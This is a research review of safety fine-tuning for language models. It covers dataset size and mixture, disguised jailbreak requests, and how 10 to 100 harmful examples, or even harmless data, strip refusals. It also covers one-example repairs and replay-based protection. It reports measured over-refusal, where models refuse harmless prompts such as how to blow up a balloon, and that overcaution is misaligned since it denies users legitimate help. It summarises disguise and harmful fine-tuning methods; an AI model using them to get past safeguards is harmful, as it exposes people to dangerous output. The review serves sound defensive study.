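A model trained on tens of thousands of plain examples still answered more than half of the disguised harmful requests. Training on disguised requests alone carried over only partly to plain ones. When the training set had no harmless examples in the same disguises, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that used one, so it seems to have learned to refuse the disguise itself. This is good evidence that a safety set has to include each of these types, but it doesn't show how many of each are necessary.

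Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of examples. The first 20,000, drawn from all four types, cut compliance with disguised requests from 71.0% to 4.3%, and the next 180,000 cut it to 1.7%. The researchers made these test requests in the same way as the training data, so jailbreak prompts from another source are a more informative test. On those prompts, compliance fell from 66.0% to 22.3% with 20,000 examples and to 14.0% with 200,000. On requests to reproduce copyrighted text, compliance stayed at 33.8% with 20,000 examples but fell to 20.0% with 200,000. The later examples therefore helped, mostly where the first 20,000 had left compliance high.

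In another series, they mixed smaller sets of safety examples with 150,000 general instructions and measured a combined score, the average of the share of harmful requests the model didn't answer and the share of harmless ones it didn't refuse. Even 2,000 safety examples raised the score considerably, but passing 95% took up to 60,000. The number needed depends heavily on what score the researchers treat as sufficient.

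More data did not help when the examples were poor. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on three existing public safety sets, and it answered 66.0% of plain harmful requests, more than the model with no safety examples. They suspect that the preferred responses in two of these sets were better than the alternatives but still not good. Kumar and colleagues later measured the same defect.

### A direct test with 2,400 examples

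Li and colleagues tested the case for size more directly. Their dataset, Less is Safer (LIS), has 1,200 safety demonstrations and 1,200 borderline prompts with helpful answers. They compared it with WildJailbreak and with TRIDENT, a synthetic dataset whose harmful requests are written in the voices of many personas. TRIDENT has two versions, Core (26,000 examples) and Edge (19,000), and neither includes borderline prompts. The researchers also drew 2,400 examples at random from each of the three large sets to separate the effect of size from that of content.

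They chose the safety half of LIS with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They gave each feature j a score by comparing how often it was active in safety prompts with how often it was active in general instructions:

$$\text{score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

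A feature counts as safety-related if its score is positive, meaning it is active more often in the safety data. The size of the score only breaks ties. TRIDENT-Edge had 54,390 such features. Li and colleagues then picked prompts one at a time, always taking the one that added the most uncovered features per word. A 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked eighth because it touched on fraud, legal loopholes and accountability. A 212-word prompt that kept returning to violent protest came last.

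For the other half, one language model rewrote harmless prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, until a safety classifier flagged them, and a second model discarded any that had become truly harmful. For example, a prompt about writing to a public figure became a question about following an official's public appearances to voice disapproval. The second model had rejected an earlier draft, about how to track the official's private schedule, as stalking. A specialist reviewed 200 of the finished prompts and found 91% suitable.

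The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base on each dataset with identical settings. They had first trained the Llama model on Alpaca, and it had no safety training. The table shows the average of six scores for harmful compliance and of five for over-refusal.

| Training set | Examples | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, harmful compliance | Qwen, over-refusal |
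|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, full | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

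Li and colleagues rank the datasets by an F1 score. With c for average harmful compliance and r for average over-refusal, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-c)(1-r)}{(1-c)+(1-r)}$$

LIS has the highest F1 on both models, at 82.3 for Llama and 87.1 for Qwen. The full WildJailbreak set is second, with 79.4 and 79.7. LIS leads because its models refuse fewer harmless prompts, but they also answered about twice as many harmful requests as models trained on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge. F1 penalizes a point of over-refusal about as much as a point of harmful compliance, so a developer who worries more about harmful answers could reasonably prefer the random sample.

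The best evidence about dataset size comes from the random samples, where 2,400 examples from either TRIDENT set did nearly as well for Llama as the whole set. But if breadth needs more data, the gains from adding it should be largest on disguised requests, and an average score can hide those gains. S-Eval and SALAD-Bench, two of the safety benchmarks, score disguised requests separately.

| Corpus | Benchmark | Llama, 2,400 random | Llama, full set | Qwen, 2,400 random | Qwen, full set |
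|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | SALAD-Bench | 1.4% | 1.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | S-Eval | 8.1% | 7.3% | 13.4% | 8.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core | SALAD-Bench | 2.5% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| TRIDENT-Core | S-Eval | 10.0% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| WildJailbreak | SALAD-Bench | 33.1% | 14.9% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| WildJailbreak | S-Eval | 32.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% | 24.8% |

A larger dataset clearly helped in two cases. The full WildJailbreak set more than halved Llama's compliance with SALAD-Bench's disguised requests, while compliance with the plain ones hardly changed (5.9% to 5.7%). The full TRIDENT-Edge set cut Qwen's compliance with disguised requests on both benchmarks, again with little change on plain ones. These gains are expected if breadth needs more data. In other cases, the gains from a larger set were small or absent, and Qwen did slightly worse on SALAD-Bench with 262,000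 WildJailbreak examples than with 2,400. How much a larger set helps therefore depends on both the corpus and the starting model.

Even the clear gains may not come from variety alone. Every run lasted two epochs, so a model trained on the full WildJailbreak set received about 16,000 updates, compared with 150 for the random sample. The runs also left out the general instructions that Jiang and colleagues had mixed with WildJailbreak, so they don't show how well the dataset works when used as intended.

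The content of a safety dataset could matter more than its size. About half of WildJailbreak consists of harmful requests, so a random sample of 2,400 examples contains roughly 1,200, the same number as LIS. But Llama answered 17.7% of harmful requests after training on the WildJailbreak sample and 4.4% after training on LIS. For Qwen, the two rates were almost equal.

### Does coverage explain the result?

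Li and colleagues attribute much of their result to how they selected examples. They had a language model label which features concern safety, and their 1,200 selected prompts covered 91.7% of those features, compared with 70.8% for a random 1,200. They also drew 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core in five ways and trained Llama on each set. Their method produced the lowest compliance on five of six tests. On SALAD-Bench's disguised requests, Llama complied 10.0% of the time after training on their selection, compared with 19.7% after training on a random sample.

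Choosing examples for coverage seems to help, but the number of safety features covered can't be a complete measure of a good safety set. The researchers built one of the five sets to cover as few features as possible, and it should have done badly if coverage were what mattered. Its average compliance was 13.2%, practically the same as the random sample's 13.1%, and it beat the random sample on three of the six tests.

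Another set used the same method without dividing by the number of words, which favoured long prompts. After training on it, Llama handled disguised requests nearly as well, but it handled plain requests worse than after training on any of the other four sets. Transfer between plain and disguised requests was incomplete, as it was for WildJailbreak and for the questions and instructions of Bianchi and colleagues.

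### Number and mixture

To find out what each half of LIS contributes, Li and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400-example versions containing only one kind of example. With safety examples alone, it answered 2.1% of harmful requests and refused 56.5% of harmless ones. With borderline examples alone, it answered 27.4% of harmful requests and refused 18.1% of harmless ones. With the mixture, it answered 4.4% of harmful requests and refused 27.7% of harmless ones.

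The borderline half also affected how the model handled disguised requests. The answers in that half help with the legitimate part of a prompt and decline the risky part, and about 65% of them end with a sentence beginning "I hope this". The model trained on LIS ended 20% of its safe responses to S-Eval's disguised requests this way, while models trained on safety examples alone never did.

The same researchers also trained Llama on 600 to 1,800 examples from TRIDENT-Edge, with no borderline prompts, and over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%, which seems to contradict the severe over-refusal in this ablation. Harmful compliance fell from 2.75% at 600 examples to 1.00% at 1,000 and 0.70% at 1,800. The drop up to 1,000 is clear, but the later drop is only six responses out of 2,000, which is within sampling error. The test requests also came from TRIDENT-Edge, so the results show how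 quickly a model learns one corpus but provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request.

Li and colleagues do not explain why over-refusal was so much lower in the sweep, but their appendices describe quite different set-ups. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in the sweep, partly because it kept over-refusal on XSTest low, and a rate ten times higher in the ablation. They measured over-refusal on 500 rewritten OR-Bench prompts in the sweep and on five outside benchmarks in the ablation. No experiment changed only one of these factors, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gap between 12% and 56.5%.

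The two experiments also varied different things: the sweep changed only the number of safety examples, while the ablation changed the mixture. The sweep started at 600 examples, by which point most of the rise in over-refusal may already have happened. When Li and colleagues changed the mixture under the sweep's settings, adding 600 borderline examples to 1,200 safety examples lowered over-refusal from 12.0% to 4.0%, and adding 1,200 lowered it to 1.4%. Under the ablation's settings, going from 2,400 to 19,000 TRIDENT-Edge examples changed over-refusal by only a few points, down for Llama and up for Qwen. The results are therefore consistent. Once a model had trained on several hundred safety examples, adding more made little difference to over-refusal, but it fell substantially when borderline prompts were added.

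### Disguises that don't carry over

The clearest evidence on what variety means comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for the experts that were more active when a disguised request succeeded than when the model refused the plain version of that request. They trained only those experts, about 10–15% of each layer, to refuse. Then they trained the router to send disguised requests through the same experts as plain ones.

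They tested three kinds of disguise. The table shows how often Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, responded safely to disguised requests.

| Disguise in the training data | Altered text | Nested fiction | Persuasive rewording | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Altered text | 100% | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Nested fiction | 2% | 100% | 19% | 9% |
| Persuasive rewording | 0% | 6% | 100% | 16% |
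| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

Training on one disguise taught models to respond safely to that disguise but mostly not to the others. The training carried over much better to new topics. A smaller model, OLMoE, trained on altered text, responded safely to every altered request in a second benchmark with different harmful requests, but to only 30% and 18% of those in the other two disguises. At least in these experiments, a safety set needed variety in how requests were disguised more than in their subject.

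Training on single requests also doesn't cover conversations that become harmful only over several turns. Against an automated attacker that adapted to its replies, OLMoE responded safely 20% of the time after training on single requests and 45–55% after training on whole conversations.

None of this required especially large training sets. When Liang and colleagues trained on 25–50% of their disguised requests, the models usually did as well as when trained on all of them, though results for persuasive rewording were less consistent. They don't give the number of examples behind these percentages, and the finding applies to their training method.

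Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights gave a different pattern. After training on persuasive rewording alone, the Qwen model responded safely to 99% of harmful requests in altered text and to all of those in nested fiction. But it also refused 97% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so it probably handled the unfamiliar disguises more by refusing almost everything than by recognising harm.

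## The case that refusals are fragile, and how little it takes to restore them

Some researchers worry less about how many examples it takes to teach a model to refuse than about whether the refusals survive further training. Companies routinely fine-tune chat models for new tasks, and every run changes the weights that produce refusals. In their view, a behaviour that ten to a hundred examples can remove was never secure, however well the model scored before. A harmful-compliance rate of 0% applies only to the weights that were tested, and anyone who can train the model further can change them.

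The experiments behind this view are hard to dispute, but they don't show whether fine-tuning erases a model's earlier safety training or only overrides it. If the training is only overridden, refusals should take very little effort to restore, and in several experiments they did.

### How few harmful examples it takes

Qi and colleagues made the case in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B chat, both of which had already had extensive safety training. They fine-tuned each model on sets of 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, then tested it on their benchmark of 330 requests, none of which appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table counts only responses that scored 5.

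| Model | Before | 10 harmful examples | 50 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The GPT-3.5 Turbo results after fine-tuning each have a margin of error of three to four points, so they don't clearly show that 100 examples did more damage than ten. Llama 2 held up better against ten examples, but 50 took it to about 80%, and another 50 did not raise that figure. Supporters of small safety sets expect a steep change followed by a plateau, and these results show the same pattern with safety getting worse instead of better.

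Qi and colleagues contrast these sets with the thousands or millions of examples that developers use for safety training. They conclude that the safety training of the time made "relatively surface-level changes" to the models. Some of the gap in numbers may come from a difference in the tasks rather than from weak safety training. Safety training has to teach a model to refuse some requests and answer others that look very similar, while a harmful set only has to make the model answer everything, without telling requests apart.

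Newer models have been no more resistant. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 harmful examples, and its harmful-compliance rate on the same 330 requests rose from 0.0% to 96.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 1.5% to 95.5%.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

A model can lose some of its refusals even when its training data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models for one epoch on public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. They used the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly and, for Llama 2 only, LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of questions and answers about images.

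| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. The losses are much smaller than those from 100 harmful examples, even though these datasets are far larger. They still matter because the people fine-tuning the model may not notice them. A company that builds a homework assistant from a safe model could reasonably assume that the result is also safe.

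The losses were also uneven, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently more vulnerable than other categories for both models and all datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these categories less well, though the pretraining data could be responsible instead. The first explanation would fit the results of Kumar and colleagues, who found a high rate of compliance with malware requests after training on few examples of them.

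In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss from much less data. They fine-tuned all the weights of two newer models on 100 random Alpaca examples. Llama 3.1 8B went from answering 6.2% of harmful requests to 75.4%, and Qwen2.5 7B went from 7.3% to 63.6%, averaged over two seeds. They also tried the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training. Llama still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% for a random 100 in the same experiment, so a few examples that happen to resemble harmful training can't account for most of the damage.

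Some of these figures reflect the training's wider damage to the model as much as the fragility of its refusals. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It isn't surprising that a model that lost so much general knowledge also lost its refusals. Qwen is better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because its MMLU score fell by less than five points while its harmful compliance rose by 56 points.

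Whether 100 harmless examples destroy a model's refusals also depends on the training method. When Guo and colleagues repeated the 100-example experiment using LoRA instead of training all the weights, Llama answered 2.4% of harmful requests and Qwen 4.5%, both lower than before training. With 5,000 examples, the rates rose to 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of refusals worse.

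Refusals are easy to shift, and harmless fine-tuning can even make a model refuse more. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a study of how to recover abilities that fine-tuning has damaged, reports on a model that refused 100% of HarmBench's harmful requests after training on ordinary data. The model's over-refusal rate on XSTest also rose, from 2.8% to 15.6%.

### Safety examples in the same run

One obvious remedy is to add safety examples to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with demonstrations from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They mixed these demonstrations with the 100 harmful examples, with the ten examples that taught the model to call itself an obedient agent, and with Alpaca. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate, with the number of safety examples in brackets.

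| Other training data | No safety examples | Smallest addition | Middle addition | Largest addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 obedience examples | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Safety examples helped in every case, but no mixture brought the model back to its starting rate of answering harmful requests, which was between 0% and 5.5% depending on the system prompt. With one safety example for every harmful one, GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 23% of harmful requests. With Alpaca, 250 safety examples removed nearly 40% of the increase in that rate, and using 1,000 instead made no measurable difference.

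This last result counts against the claim that 500 demonstrations are enough, because the demonstrations came from the same dataset that the claim is based on. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI had originally trained the model to be safe with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that a few hundred demonstrations may not be as effective. The two experiments also used different measures, since Bianchi and colleagues reported average harmfulness and not a harmful-compliance rate.

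### One safety example, used afterwards

In these mixtures, the model learned from harmful and safe examples in the same run, so some updates worked against others. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the model on safety data alone, after the harmful fine-tuning was over. A single demonstration was enough to restore refusals. In it, the user asks "How can I bypass system security checks?" and the response is "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." They trained on this one example for ten epochs, which meant ten updates to the weights.

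The table shows the results on the same 330 requests, with a classifier from HarmBench as the judge.

| Model | Before | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair | Safety examples in the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% | 10 |

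OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the GPT-4.1 result shows that ten are enough for that model but doesn't show whether one would be. The result is still important because almost everything else known about restoring refusals comes from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The repair returned each model roughly to its original level of safety, which could still be low. Mistral 7B answered almost a quarter of harmful requests before anyone tampered with it, and about one in six after the repair.

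The repair worked about as well when the damage was worse. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 answered 99.4% of the requests, and training on one safety example again reduced this to 0.0%. The repair also worked on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with no sign that the larger models needed more training.

Zhang and colleagues also repaired models that refused less after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the open models to write database queries, solve school mathematics problems or summarise conversations. Llama 3.1 then answered between 7.6% and 30.9% of harmful requests, and in each case the single safety example reduced this to 0.0%. Its scores on the new tasks didn't change, and Mistral's and Qwen's fell by at most 0.3 points. GPT-4.1 answered 12.4% of harmful requests after training on database queries and 0.0% after the ten-example repair. Its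 score on the queries fell from 100.0 to 99.8.

The repair is also fast. On a Llama 2 model trained to write database queries, it took about a minute of extra GPU time and reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered to 0.0%. Lisa, an earlier method that uses safety data during fine-tuning, took about 12 minutes and left the model answering 12.0% of harmful requests. The only other method in the comparison to reach 0.0% took almost two and a half hours.

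Guo and colleagues, a separate group, similarly needed ten safety examples to bring compliance with harmful requests down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. They also recovered some refusals without any further training by making the model begin its response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". For two versions of Llama 3.1 that they had given extra safety training and then fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, this reduced compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% and from 59.6% to 2.1%. Since the phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, they infer that the model still had that information. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because a response that opens with an apology will tend to continue as a refusal whatever the request. A fair test would have tried the same opening on harmless requests.

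The training results are stronger evidence that fine-tuning overrides safety training without erasing it. After ten updates on one short exchange about security checks, the model refused requests involving fraud, hate speech and privacy. That exchange can't teach a model about all these subjects, so the model must have learned about them elsewhere. Every model in these experiments had gone through safety training at some point, so the results are weak evidence of how many examples it takes to teach refusals in the first place. LIMA's model had no earlier safety training, and 13 safety examples did not make it safe.

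Being easy to restore does not make refusals secure. If ten small updates can switch a behaviour on, a similar number can probably switch it off. The easy repair suggests that harmful fine-tuning does less lasting damage than it seems to, but also that refusals depend on a small part of what the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues support the second reading with an analysis of the updates, which they found to be concentrated in a few directions.

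### How far the one-example result can be trusted

The single example was not a random one. Zhang and colleagues selected it from 256 candidates, which they built from harmful requests in 11 categories and refusals written by the original Llama 2. In slightly simplified form, their search looks for the safety set D that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \text{harmful}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,p_D(\cdot \mid u)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \text{task}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_*(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,p_D(\cdot \mid u)\big)$$

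Here p₀ is the original model, p\* is the model after harmful or task-specific fine-tuning, and p_D is that model after further training on D. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The best example therefore makes the repaired model respond like the original to harmful requests and like the fine-tuned model to everything else.

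This search needs the original model and a collection of harmful requests like those in the fine-tuning data. A company that runs a fine-tuning service has both. Someone who downloads a damaged model may have neither, but they could use the published example, since it worked on every open model in the study.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of example matters by repairing a Llama 2 model with narrower examples, one from each of 11 categories of harm. Before the repair, the model answered 95.2% of harmful requests.

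| Category of the single example | Harmful compliance after the repair |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 3.0% |
| Child abuse | 3.3% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 12.4% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Three general examples did better than the narrow ones, with rates of 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% against an average of 7.4%. One of the general examples simply asks how to do something harmful or illegal. Even the worst narrow example undid most of the damage, so careful selection seems to account for only the last few points of the recovery. However, each category had only one example, so the ranking may reflect the wording of particular examples more than their categories.

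Zhang and colleagues report no test of over-refusal in the main text or the appendix, which is a more serious gap. They measured performance on database queries, mathematics, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, but none of these tests is designed to include borderline prompts. A model could do well on all of them and still refuse to explain how airport security works.

The safety example used to repair the models probably did more than restore their old behaviour, which could be a problem. After the repair, Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral all complied with harmful requests slightly less often than they had originally. The wording of their refusals changed too. In a published response to a request about explosives, the repaired Llama 3.1 declines in two short sentences and ends with "Please follow safety guidelines", which closely resembles the training example. The original model had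 explained why the request was dangerous and illegal.

The researchers mention over-refusal only in an appendix, where they edit the weights directly along the main directions of the safety update instead of training the model. Performance on the ordinary task fell rapidly when the edit exceeded about 1.2 times its standard strength, which they attribute to the model refusing harmless requests. They also found that training on more safety examples made the model only a little safer and its database queries noticeably worse. Both results suggest that a repair can easily go too far, so developers should run an over-refusal test such as XSTest before and after making one.

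Further fine-tuning can also undo the repair. Zhang and colleagues assume a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers and repairs each one before making it available. The customer never receives the weights, so the company always trains last. With open models, anyone can download the repaired weights and fine-tune them on another harmful set, and Zhang and colleagues give no evidence that a repaired model would resist this any better than the original did. For open models, restoration therefore helps people who want a safe model and have damaged one by accident, but it doesn't stop people who want an unsafe one.

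### Keeping refusals during ordinary fine-tuning

A developer could also try to prevent accidental damage instead of repairing it. Qi and colleagues suggested that companies with fine-tuning services could add safety data to every customer's dataset, and that open-source training tools could do so by default. The natural choice for this safety data is the data that originally made the model safe, but most developers don't publish it.

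Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, get around this by having the model write a substitute. Their method adapts generative replay, in which a model generates examples of what it learned earlier and trains on them alongside new material so that it doesn't forget. They asked each model to produce requests it would have refused, across 38 areas such as theft and self-harm, and then to respond to them. They removed near-duplicates, off-topic requests and requests whose text was unusually predictable or unpredictable. A safety classifier, WildGuard, then flagged fewer than 10% of the responses as unsafe. For those, the researchers told the model that the request was harmful and had it write a refusal instead. The whole process took about 13 minutes per model on one GPU.

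They made these examples 10% of the training data for five harmless tasks, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Each run used about 720 to 1,020 safety examples, with as many flagged cases as were available, up to half. For comparison, they filled the same 10% with examples from two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, after removing responses labelled unsafe. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over four test sets. For the fine-tuned models, the percentage is also averaged over the five tasks.

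| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With 10% Aegis | With 10% BeaverTails | With 10% self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

The self-generated data prevented the loss in all four models. Only OLMo 2's original safety data is public, and using it gave a rate of 0.6%, so the substitute was at least as good. The test was not very hard, however, because fine-tuning on the tasks alone raised the rates by 0.4 to 8.3 points, far less than in Guo and colleagues' experiments. This is probably in part because Fang and colleagues used a much lower learning rate. It is unknown whether 10% would be enough under harsher training.

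For Llama 3 and Mistral, the final rates are well below the starting ones, so the data must have done more than preserve old behaviour. Most of the gain for Llama came from the rewritten refusals. Without filtering or rewriting, the self-generated data left Llama's rate at 5.9%, hardly better than with no safety data. Dropping the flagged responses, which left only examples of what the model already did well, gave 5.0%, while rewriting them as refusals gave 0.6%. The most useful examples were therefore requests that the model had been getting wrong.

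Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse than adding nothing. Even after filtering by label, many of its responses evidently teach a model to comply, which fits the trouble Kumar and colleagues had with it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the single-example repair, also found in *DataRx* that random samples from public safety datasets gave inconsistent protection and sometimes did harm. When they added 1% safety examples to the training data for seven tasks, Llama 3 8B answered an average of 59.2% of harmful requests if they chose the examples at random from BeaverTails, but 13.7% if they favoured requests from that dataset that the model handled badly.

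A larger share of safety data isn't always better, either. In the GR-SAP experiments, the model minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\log p_\theta(a \mid u)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{safety}}\left[\log p_\theta(a \mid u)\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

Here r is the share of safety examples in the data, so the weight λ is 0.11 when r is 10% and 0.43 when r is 30%. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance usually fell as the share rose to about 10%, then increased at larger shares. Llama 3, trained on school mathematics, answered 0.9% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test with a 10% share and 8.1% with a 30% share. The researchers suspect that too much added data shifts the model away from its original behaviour. They may also have run short of flagged requests at the higher share, which would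 have left the mixture with a larger proportion of easy ones. They cite a theoretical limit on the loss of safety that gets tighter as λ grows, which would seem to favour a larger share. The results don't contradict this limit, since it only restricts how large the loss can be, but a developer can't use it to choose a share.

This protection lowered most models' accuracy on their new tasks by less than one point, but Mistral lost more. Its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions and from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, although the pronoun result varied widely between runs. Fang and colleagues, like the group behind the single-example repair, did not measure over-refusal, and the ordinary task data in the mixture may not keep it low. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that safety training combined with about 22,000 general examples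 from Alpaca consistently produced strong over-refusal, while safety training combined with 248 harmless examples written to resemble the harmful requests produced much less.

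## Whether over-refusal comes from the number of examples or their content

Dataset size can't fully explain over-refusal if 248 well-chosen harmless examples can reduce it more than 22,000 general ones. However, the number of safety examples seemed to be the cause in the first experiment to vary it, by Bianchi and colleagues, where over-refusal rose with the number of demonstrations. Li and colleagues cite that result as a reason to keep safety sets small.

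That sweep couldn't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their content. Nearly all of the added demonstrations paired a harmful request with the same kind of response, so a model trained on more examples was also trained on more repetitions of the same apology. A fair test would vary each factor while holding the other fixed, which Kim and Kim did using demonstrations from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset.

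### The same requests with different responses

Most responses in that dataset begin with a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with that request", followed by a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim found both parts in 222 of 256 sampled responses. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite all 256 responses in their safety set into this form, then produce versions that dropped, moved or reworded one part and changed the rest as little as possible. In one version, the rationale names the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), and in another it is generic ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal").

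They fine-tuned four pretrained models for ten epochs on each version plus the same 1,024 general instructions. The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered. The remainder is its over-refusal rate.

| Responses in the safety set | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale (standard) | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
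| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 58% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Rationale only, generic | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Rationale only, request-specific | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Every row uses the same 256 requests, so the number of examples can't explain these differences. Dropping the refusal statement increased the share of harmless prompts that the models answered by 24 to 32 percentage points. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on standard responses apologised and warned about handling balloons safely, while the one trained on rationales gave instructions. The model trained on rationales still didn't help when asked how to blow up a house, but it called the act illegal and dangerous without saying that it was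 refusing. Llama answered at most 6% of the requests in each of two collections of harmful requests, whichever version of the examples it was trained on.

Moving the statement from the beginning of the response to the end also raised the share of harmless prompts the models answered by 10 to 24 percentage points, although the responses contained almost exactly the same words. Naming the requested act in the rationale, rather than using generic wording, added another 12 to 14 points.

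Length could also have explained the effect, because the rationales averaged 361 characters and the statements 89. Kim and Kim therefore cut each rationale to its first sentence, for an average of 98 characters. The four models still answered between 69% and 74% of the harmless prompts. Removing the statement also raised the share answered in much larger models, from 50% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 42% to 79% for Qwen2.5 72B.

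The same difference appeared without any fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put five example exchanges in the prompt of a pretrained model, three of them safety demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B answered 52% of XSTest's harmless prompts when those three contained standard responses, and 81% when they contained only rationales. Mistral went from 49% to 72% and Gemma from 63% to 81%. Over-refusal on this scale evidently doesn't require hundreds of safety examples.

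### When a fixed opening becomes a signal

When nearly every safety demonstration opens with an apology and hardly any general demonstration does, the model can easily learn the pattern. It may then apologize whenever a prompt contains words that were common in the harmful requests. If so, repeating an opening could cause problems even when the opening has nothing to do with refusing.

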